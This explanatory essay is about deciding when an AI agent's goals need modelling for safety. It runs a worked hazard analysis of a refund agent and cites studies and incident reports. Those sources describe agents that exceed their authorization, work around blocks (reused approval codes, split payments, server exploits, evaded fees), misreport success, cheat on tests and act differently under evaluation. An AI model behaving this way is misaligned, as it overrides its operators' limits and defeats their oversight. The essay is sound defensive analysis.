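Evidence from inside the system can narrow the range of predictions if it shows which goal or beliefs guide the agent's choices. An activation probe doesn't establish this by itself. Internal evidence can also mislead. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. An analyst who took the wall for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would run there and stay. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

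## When the agent model is required and when a simpler one will do

The shop can't be certain what its agent will do in the week without approvals, but it still has to decide how much to spend on predicting this. An agent model costs money because someone has to write down candidate goals, test them against rules and build safeguards against the workarounds those goals predict. One view is that any system that plans and persists needs this work. Another is that the work makes sense only where a goal predicts behaviour better than rules do. A security engineer might prefer to skip it and limit what the agent can do, whatever its goal.

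### Always, if the system plans and persists

Levine holds that the safety of an AI agent depends crucially on its goals and beliefs. If so, an analysis that omits them leaves out the most important part. Brown and Cox (2011) make a more detailed argument about terrorism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Conventional risk analysis assigns a probability to each possible failure, as it would to an earthquake. Brown and Cox argue that this goes wrong when the hazard is a person who gathers information before choosing what to do.

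In one example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so a defender using a conventional analysis would expect B and spend the whole budget guarding against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will switch to A. In that case, guarding only against B would save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget would save 576,000.

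The refund agent may also switch plans when one is blocked. A rule model predicts that turning off the credit tool during outages will save the shop the $2,000 a month it loses in wasted credits. If the agent then reuses old approval codes on half of the affected tickets, the shop will save only $1,000 a month.

Not all risk analysts agree with Brown and Cox. Rios and Rios Insua note that other researchers defend conventional methods for terrorism, and Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, treat the question as the analyst's choice. Brown and Cox's own example also gives a reason not to model goals every time. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, the attacker would choose B anyway, and the conventional advice would be right. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision.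 An agent that can only look up orders may plan and persist as much as any other, but knowing its goal might not change what the shop does.

### Only where a goal predicts better

If we adopt the agent model only when tests show that a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than rules do, we rely on evidence and not on people's readiness to see minds everywhere. In 2015 the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote, in a line that Arbel and colleagues quote, that "little is gained, and much is arguably lost" by pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent.

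Today's agents are harder to explain with a simpler model. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay report an experiment in which an agent had to set up a web server despite missing files, wrong permissions and settings that became corrupted partway through. In 50 trials, the agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, including a different programming language, and never substituted an easier goal, even when it gave up. This behaviour fits a goal better than a fixed routine, but Gervais and Nay don't compare the goal explanation with a rule-based model. The obstacles also didn't encourage the agent to pursue anything else, so it is not very surprising that it kept to the task.

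A bigger problem with this position is that the model with the better overall record may miss the few cases that matter. Suppose a wholesaler uses the same refund agent for 20,000 tickets a month, and the agent's usual route is blocked on 200. It hands over 198 of those and deals with the other 2 by a workaround that does serious harm. A rule model that always predicts a handover is right on 99% of the blocked tickets. An agent model that predicts workarounds on 50 of them, including both harmful ones, is right on only 76%. The wholesaler would still be unwise to choose the rule model, because it misses both harmful workarounds. The agent model's 48 false alarms also cost money, but the wholesaler can compare that cost with the harm.

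### Permissions alone

A limit on what the agent can do works whatever its motive, as the empty account in Liu and colleagues' tests showed. It works even if the agent is obeying an instruction that a fraudster hid in a ticket. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such limits with training a model never to do something, which works only with some probability. A check that stops 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The paper cites one system of fine-grained permissions that cut the success rate of attacks in tests from 41.2% to 2.2%.

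*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and recommends granting risky tools only when the task needs them. The shop could make the goodwill credit available only on tickets where the courier's records show a late parcel. That would prevent the $45 workaround without anyone deciding what the agent wants.

But a list of permissions doesn't show which permitted actions are likely. For example, the refund agent must be able to write to customers. The shop can't decide how many of those messages to check without some idea of when the agent would send a false one.

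Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured what agents do with this sort of freedom. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In each task, the agent could finish the job properly but was also technically able to overstep. Four models, each running in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, although the same forbidden actions were open to all of them. A list of those actions couldn't have told the best from the worst. (The researchers started from known failures, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.)

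Permissions also become unmanageable when the tools are open-ended. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list what it needs and a reviewer can check the code. An agent has no fixed program to check, because a language model, in the words of Christodorescu and colleagues, "represents all possible programs at once". An agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs access to one comment box, but its next task may need something else. If the agent works through a web browser, rules about clicks and keystrokes are useless, because the same click can do almost anything. Some researchers instead check the messages the browser sends to websites, which show more clearly what each action means. If the shop replaced its agent's handful of tools with a browser and a staff account, its list of permissions would have to cover every form in the shop's systems.

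Several agents together can do things that none of them can do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions combine when a company divides them among many agents. For instance, one agent might be able to create approval codes for testing while another can pay refunds. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, too many to examine by hand. An analyst who assumes that the agents want tickets closed can start with the groups that could close a ticket improperly.

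### A decision rule

The wholesaler should require an agent model when the expected loss from the workarounds it would reveal is greater than the cost of the extra analysis and safeguards:

n × L > C

Here n is the number of harmful workarounds per month that the wholesaler could prevent with the agent model but not with cheaper measures, L is the average loss from each, and C is the monthly cost. The table applies this to two versions of the agent, one that can make payments and one that can only read records and draft replies for staff. All the numbers are illustrative.

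| | Can make payments | Read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets per month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Blocked tickets | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful workarounds | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from each | £4,000 | £50 |
| Expected monthly loss | £8,000 | £100 |
| Cost of agent model and safeguards | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Agent model required? | Yes | No |

These answers would hold even if the estimates were far off. With access to payments, the agent model is worth its cost if it prevents more than 0.75 harmful workarounds a month, or about one for every 270 blocked tickets. With read-only access, it would have to prevent more than 60 a month. Even if the read-only agent overstepped on 26.6% of blocked tickets, the highest rate that Zhang and colleagues found, and every case cost £50, the monthly loss would be £2,660, which is less than the agent model would cost. The wholesaler therefore does not need to examine the read-only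 agent's goal, however strongly it seems to have one.

The £50 figure needs checking, because reading can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting as an agent, to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. If a breach like this cost £4,000, the read-only agent would need the same analysis as the one that makes payments.

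One month without harmful workarounds does not justify setting n to zero, because there is a 14% chance of such a month even if they occur twice a month on average. The wholesaler would need about four months without any to be 95% confident that the average is below 0.75 a month, and only if conditions stayed the same. The log is almost useless for very rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing £5 million is an expected monthly loss of £5,000, which is enough to justify the agent model, but ten years of records would probably contain no such event. The list of permissions helps here because it shows how large the loss could be.

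Cheap limits should be in place before anyone decides whether to build a full agent model, because they reduce the loss the model could prevent. Suppose the wholesaler requires a person to approve any payment over £500. If the two workarounds then cost £500 each, the expected loss is £1,000 and the full agent model is no longer worth £3,000. But an agent that wanted a £4,000 ticket closed might make eight payments of £500. An analyst could notice this in a few minutes by asking what the agent would do if it had that goal. This informal use of the agent model takes so little time that it is worth doing even for systems that don't justify a full programme of tests.

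### What each mistake costs

The wholesaler may be unsure whether an agent model would reveal the harmful workarounds, since a random blunder could also have caused them. The model costs £3,000 a month and would prevent a monthly loss of £8,000 if the agent has the goal, so it is worth paying for if the probability of the goal exceeds 3,000/8,000, or 37.5%. For the earlier shop, 2.5% was enough to justify the much cheaper precaution of turning off the credit tool, so there is no single level of confidence at which a system starts to need an agent model.

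Wrongly attributing a goal can also lead people to blame the agent for its operator's decisions, which is one harm this calculation omits. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 101 people to divide the blame after an AI system had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Those who read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar gave it 10.2% of the blame and the company 23.2%. The other participants gave the AI 5.8% and the company 29.5%.

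This is weak evidence that talk of goals protects companies from blame. Both differences only just passed a one-sided test of significance, and the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from someone else. When people rated each party separately in another of Joo's experiments, a human-like description again increased the blame for the AI but didn't reduce the blame for the company. A note in a safety file that the refund agent acts as if it wants tickets closed is also much less vivid than a guitar-playing Tony. Still, the note should name the person who gave the agent its tools and instructions.

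The other danger is that an analyst who attributes a goal to an agent will also assume it has human restraint, such as taking more care when someone could get hurt. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in one task but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause such harm and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when overstepping would cause harm. The wholesaler therefore shouldn't expect its agent to be much more cautious because a workaround would cost £4,000 rather than £50.

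### Scoring functional intentionality

Some researchers would decide how much oversight a system needs by measuring how much it behaves as if it had intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test that makes no claim about consciousness. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, meaning that its behaviour serves a stable objective;
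- foresight, or anticipating consequences;
- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence between its means, its ends and its explanations.

The average places a system in one of five levels, and oversight should increase with the level. Chiappetta and Mahari give the example of a system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision. They score it at about 3.0, the bottom of the second-highest level, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the key clauses.

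Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. A single point on one quality changes the average by 0.2, so an evaluator who scored the contract system's foresight one point lower would have given it an average of 2.8 and put it a level lower. Averaging can also hide dangerous combinations. A refund agent that scores 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2 on the five qualities averages 2.6, and so does one that scores 4, 0, 2, 4 and 3, even though the second agent is as persistent as possible and doesn't anticipate consequences at all. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, and the shop should pay more attention to those than to the level.

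A high score doesn't show that an agent can do much damage, either. The wholesaler's two agents could get the same score even though the expected loss from one is 80 times the expected loss from the other. The test is more useful for comparing designs. Chiappetta and Mahari argue that developers choose how much of each quality to build in, for example by limiting an agent's memory or how far ahead it plans. But lowering the score won't always lower the risk, since an agent that plans less far ahead may be less likely to notice that it is about to pay a customer twice.

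In simple environments, a calculation can replace human scoring. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to compute the probability of reaching an outcome under the policy that best pursues it and under the policy that best avoids it. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the agent has little influence over the outcome, so reaching it is little evidence of intention. If they differ widely, the agent's own record is stronger evidence, though a random agent could still reach the outcome by luck.

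### Intent and responsibility in law

Courts already attribute intent without examining anyone's actual mental state. In a well-known American case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the contract because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' intentions to them. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts can use it for AI agents without making them legal persons.

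They suggest that courts consider how much initiative a system takes, whether it persists through obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. The answer could differ between areas of law. For example, if the refund agent promises a customer $45, the shop may have to pay because it presented the agent as able to make such promises, but it wouldn't follow that anyone had committed fraud.

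On this approach, humans remain responsible. Gervais and Nay think that ignoring an agent's apparent goals would help people avoid blame, because the developer, the operator and the user could each point to the system's autonomy. California's *AB 316*, as reproduced by GovBuddy, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault.

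What the operator could have foreseen therefore matters, and an agent model may be evidence of it. An influential American model code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of persistent agents accumulates, companies that use them in high-risk settings will find it harder to claim ignorance. They add that courts may treat a company that deliberately avoids stress tests as if it had known the results. Their argument is about how courts should apply existing doctrines, and is not a settled rule for AI. Still, a company can't count on protecting itself by leaving the agent's goal out of its files, though it may be in an even worse position if it records the goal and then does nothing about it.

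Arbel and colleagues want the law to go further and give AI agents incentives of their own. They propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, and lose them if it broke the law. Since almost any goal requires resources, they expect the AI systems to obey the law to keep them. This depends on much more than an as-if goal that predicts a few workarounds. The agent would need aims that last from one case to the next, and it would have to understand that it could lose resources later for breaking the law now. The threat of a fine next month would not deter a refund agent that forgets each ticket when it closes, so for now the fine has to go to the shop.

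## Carrying the goal into a hazard analysis

The wholesaler's payment agent could lose enough money through workarounds to justify an agent model. To benefit from the model, the wholesaler has to turn it into changes to the agent's tools and instructions. It can do this through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, made before the harm occurs. The procedure has five steps:

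1. Write down the goals the agent might be pursuing, including the number by which its operator judges it.
2. For each goal, list everything that could block the ordinary way of reaching it.
3. For each block, list the actions still within the agent's reach that would achieve the goal.
4. Estimate how likely each action is and how much harm it would do.
5. Change the task or the permissions, then test again.

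### Broken parts and unsafe commands

Component-failure analysis, an older method of finding hazards, doesn't involve goals. An engineer goes through the parts of a system and works out what would happen if each one broke. If the approval system goes down, refunds are delayed and customers complain, so the engineer might recommend a backup. But the analysis doesn't cover what the agent will try next. It also leaves out obstacles that aren't faults. If the wholesaler requires a person to approve any payment over £500, that rule blocks a £4,000 refund even when everything is working as intended.

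Accidents can happen even when every part works. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and turned off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards like this, which come from unsafe control rather than broken parts.

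An analyst using STPA starts with the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. At the wholesaler, managers set targets for the support team, the team writes the agent's instructions, and the agent sends commands to the payment and credit tools. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For example, a goodwill credit is unsafe if the agent grants it to get around an outage or before looking up the order. The analyst then asks why the agent might give an unsafe command. One possible reason is a false picture of the system it controls, such as a belief that the credit is an approved substitute for a refund.

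Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published safety argument about controlling an untrusted AI system, and found that it can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's work, then turning the results into rules that software can enforce on data flows and sequences of tool calls.

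STPA suits the refund agent better than component-failure analysis does, because it covers tools that work as designed. However, seven tools and four ways for each command to be unsafe make 28 entries, and STPA doesn't rank them by likelihood. It also doesn't predict which one the agent will turn to after a safeguard blocks its first choice. A candidate goal can help with both. The wholesaler can list the unsafe commands with STPA, then use candidate goals to work out which ones are likely to follow each block.

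### From a goal to the remaining routes

In the wholesaler's case, the candidate goals might be "this ticket is settled under the refund terms", "the customer's problem is solved", "this ticket is marked closed" and "as many tickets as possible are closed each day". Tests that distinguish between them may already have ruled some out, and the rest stay on the list.

The last goal is the measured proxy, a number that stands in for what the operator wants. It deserves its own entry because it opens up new routes, such as closing a ticket and opening another about the same refund, which would raise the daily count but do nothing for the customer. If the developers have kept whichever changes raised the count, the agent's behaviour may favour a high count even if the agent never sees it.

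The analyst can find what might block the agent by listing the steps it would ordinarily take to reach the goal and what each step needs. A refund, for example, needs an order record, an approval code, a working payment tool and a closing form that accepts the result. Any of these could be missing, late or contradictory, or a person or system could refuse it. The analyst should also list limits on the agent, such as a maximum number of tool calls, and the possibility that staff will order it to stop.

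For each block, the analyst then goes through the agent's tools, first one at a time and then in combination. Seven tools make only 21 pairs. Messages count as actions too, because the agent might persuade a customer to withdraw a request or tell a colleague that a manager has approved it.

The list will still be incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model came across a program on the university's server that would send back any file requested. It used the program to download the program's own source code, found a weakness in the code and exploited it to run commands on the server.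 An analyst would be unlikely to think of that route in advance, so some safeguards should rule out a result whatever the route, for instance by making it impossible for money to leave the account without a valid approval code.

### Why the agent takes a step

An agent that needs an approval code to close a ticket also has a reason to get one. Getting the code is then an instrumental goal, a means to another goal. It can have its own blocks and workarounds, such as searching old tickets for a code that still works, so the analyst has to repeat the second and third steps for each instrumental goal.

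*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that helps to find these goals. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so its destruction was a side effect.

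The definition also covers intermediate steps. To fetch coffee, a robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. Ward and colleagues count all of these as intended, because the robot could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect how well it achieves its goal. An analyst can use this result to shorten the list of possible instrumental goals, as long as the agent's model isn't very different from the analyst's.

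Suppose the refund agent reuses an old approval code during an outage. The wholesaler could change the test copy so that handing a ticket over also marks it closed. If the agent then hands tickets over and stops reusing codes, it was probably reusing them to get tickets closed. If it doesn't stop, it may have had several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine someone who gives to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, and who wouldn't give for only one of these reasons. The agent might reuse a code both to close the ticket and to get the customer paid, so the wholesaler should also try a version in which handing the ticket over guarantees both outcomes.

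This kind of test is easy to misread. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word but continued if the user said "apple" instead, as the definition predicts. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence made the danger more salient to the model. The wholesaler should therefore include a control like the apple, such as a change to the handover tool that guarantees an irrelevant outcome.

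Side effects can do as much harm as intended outcomes. If a reused code spoils the accounts department's records, the damage is the same whether or not it served the agent's goal. Reasoning from goals won't reveal most side effects, which is another reason to keep the STPA list.

### Estimating likelihood and harm

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety test measures both how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. A hazard analysis should record likelihood and severity separately, because preventing many small losses requires different safeguards than preventing one large loss.

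Anthropic's October report shows what sort of workaround to expect. Most of the behaviours it describes are what the company calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for reading web pages. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Each case involves a goal, a restriction that blocked it, and an available way around that restriction.

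One case doesn't fit this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Its instructions prohibited purchases and logins but not form submissions. An analyst who considered only goals would probably have missed this hazard, but one using STPA would have asked when submitting a form is unsafe.

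The wholesaler can't use the October report to estimate how often its agent will work around a block. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic was also looking for unintended actions, so the fact that most of the reported cases were workarounds doesn't mean that Claude usually works around restrictions.

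METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has published an incident catalogue with a similar limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of the 24 cases taken from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a company that publishes more will appear more often. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, for which it picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

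Other sources do give rates, though none of them measures quite what the wholesaler needs:

- Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Many sessions presumably went smoothly, so the rate among blocked ones is probably higher.
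- Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Most support tickets are much easier.
- *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that agents overstepped in up to 26.6% of runs, on tasks based on known failures.
- According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its completions.

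The last figure, 0.01% of completions, could correspond to a much higher rate among blocked tickets. If the wholesaler's 20,000 monthly tickets take six rounds each, the agent produces 120,000 completions a month, and 0.01% of those is 12. If all 12 fell on the 200 blocked tickets, the agent would be working around a restriction on 6% of them. The wholesaler could reasonably use a range of 2% to 25% for each block as a first estimate, until its own tests provide a better one.

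When estimating harm, the wholesaler should consider how long a workaround could go unnoticed. METR (2026) catalogues 44 cases and scores each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, which includes lying to users and erasing evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the catalogue could only include cases that someone caught, which weakens this conclusion, and METR itself says it can't rule out much more severe ones.

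### Four blocked tickets

The table below applies the procedure to the goal "this ticket is marked closed". All its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes the wholesaler already requires a person to approve payments over £500.

| Block (tickets per month) | Action that would still close the ticket | Loss per case | Monthly loss at 2% to 25% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval system down (120) | Pay the refund with an old approval code | £100 | £240 to £3,000 | Make each code work only once |
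| Refund over £500, nobody available to approve it (10) | Split it into payments of £500 | £4,000 | £800 to £10,000 | Limit the total paid on each ticket |
| Payment tool down (30) | Close the ticket with nothing paid | £200 | £120 to £1,500 | Accept "cannot be closed" as a result |
| Closing form needs the customer's confirmation, but the customer doesn't reply (40) | Enter a confirmation that nobody gave | £50 | £40 to £500 | Let only the customer fill in that field |

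The total loss is between £1,200 and £15,000 a month. Spending £3,000 on the agent model and its safeguards would be worthwhile if they prevented all of this loss and the agent would otherwise work around more than 5% of blocks. The large refunds make up a twentieth of the blocked tickets but two-thirds of the expected loss, so the wholesaler should test them first.

In the third row, the agent closes the ticket without solving the problem. The customer still hasn't received the money, but the ticket has left the queue, so no staff will look at it. The managers' count of closed tickets goes up as if the agent had done its job. The wholesaler may find out only when the customer complains, which may take longer if the agent has said the money is on its way.

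### Why "cannot be closed" must be an acceptable result

When the payment tool is down, the agent can't both close the ticket and settle it properly. If the wholesaler counts every open ticket as a failure, the agent can succeed only by closing the ticket without settling it properly.

Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a remedy. If an agent takes a harmful action to get some outcome, the operator can remove its reason for doing so by making a harmless action produce the same outcome. The wholesaler could let the agent mark a ticket "cannot be closed", state what is blocking it and pass it to staff, and could count this as finishing the job. An agent whose goal is to finish its assigned task then gains nothing by closing the ticket unpaid. In Anthropic's experiments, an unreleased model that had been attacking other systems always gave up once it knew it could end an impossible task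 without penalty.

If the instructions allow the new result, "cannot be closed", every measure of success has to count it when the agent reports it correctly, including the managers' count. If the agent's vendor earns a fee for each closed ticket, the vendor will have a reason to make this result rarer in the next version, and may do so by making the agent more willing to use workarounds.

If the agent's goal is specifically that the ticket is marked closed, a "cannot be closed" outcome won't remove its reason for closing unpaid tickets. The wholesaler would then also need to change the permissions, for example by making the closing tool check for a payment or a valid refusal.

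If the agent can easily report a ticket as blocked, it may do so too often. If it gave up on 1% of the 19,800 tickets that weren't blocked, staff would receive 198 needless reports a month on top of the 200 justified ones. At £5 of staff time each, the needless reports would cost £990 a month. The wholesaler can reduce this cost by automatically checking each reported block against the log. If the agent reports that the payment tool was down but the tool was working, software can return the ticket to the agent.

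### Testing again after each change

A safeguard can increase the loss if it makes the agent switch to another workaround. Suppose the agent reuses old codes on 30 of the 120 outage tickets (25%), at a cost of £100 each, and the wholesaler makes each code work only once. If the agent then closes those 30 tickets with nothing paid, at a cost of £200 each, the monthly loss rises from £3,000 to £6,000. The wholesaler should therefore repeat the tests for every row that shares a tool or a goal with the row it changed, and look for actions that aren't in the table.

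The number of tests should depend on the possible harm. After 59 runs without a workaround, the wholesaler could be 95% confident that the rate on that block is below 5%. This may be enough for false confirmations, which would then cost at most £100 a month. For split payments, a 5% rate would cost £2,000 a month. To bring that limit down to £400, the wholesaler would have to show that the rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 clean runs.

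An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would on real tickets, but agents may also behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. If the refund agent guesses that a test measures how many tickets it can close, it may use workarounds that it would avoid in real work.

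The wholesaler can measure this gap by recreating past outage tickets in its test copy and comparing the agent's actions with what the same version did at the time. If the agent uses workarounds on 20% of the recreated tickets but did so on 5% of the originals, the test overstates the risk for tickets like those. The gap may be different for blocks that have never occurred in real use, so this comparison doesn't justify dividing every test result by four.

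### Reviewing the analysis

A reviewer who wasn't involved can check that:

- the analyst wrote down the candidate goals before seeing the test results, and included the number by which managers or the vendor judge the agent;
- the blocks include rules, refusals, missing replies and orders to stop, as well as breakdowns;
- for each block, the analyst has considered every tool, and has given a reason for ruling out those that couldn't help;
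- each likelihood has a source, and it is clear whether it is a share of completions, tickets or blocked tickets;
- every block has an acceptable result that the agent can actually reach, and someone has seen the agent use it in a test;
- the list of unsafe commands includes some that serve no goal, like the false police tip;
- someone repeated the tests after the last change to the model, its tools or its instructions.

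The reviewer can also estimate how many actions are missing from the list. Suppose two people look for workarounds separately. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second person found two-thirds of the first person's workarounds. If the second person's 10 are also two-thirds of all workarounds, there are about 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because some workarounds are hard for anyone to think of.

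Some signs that the analysis was incomplete appear only later. The clearest is a workaround that is in the log but not in the table. An analyst who responds by adding one row and one prohibition is extending a rule model again, and should instead ask which goal the action served and what else would serve it. The analysis is also suspect if every safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions, or if a likelihood is zero only because the action hasn't happened yet. A log that shows no problems can also be a warning. If 200 tickets hit a block in a month and the agent reports none as impossible to close, someone should find out how it closed them.
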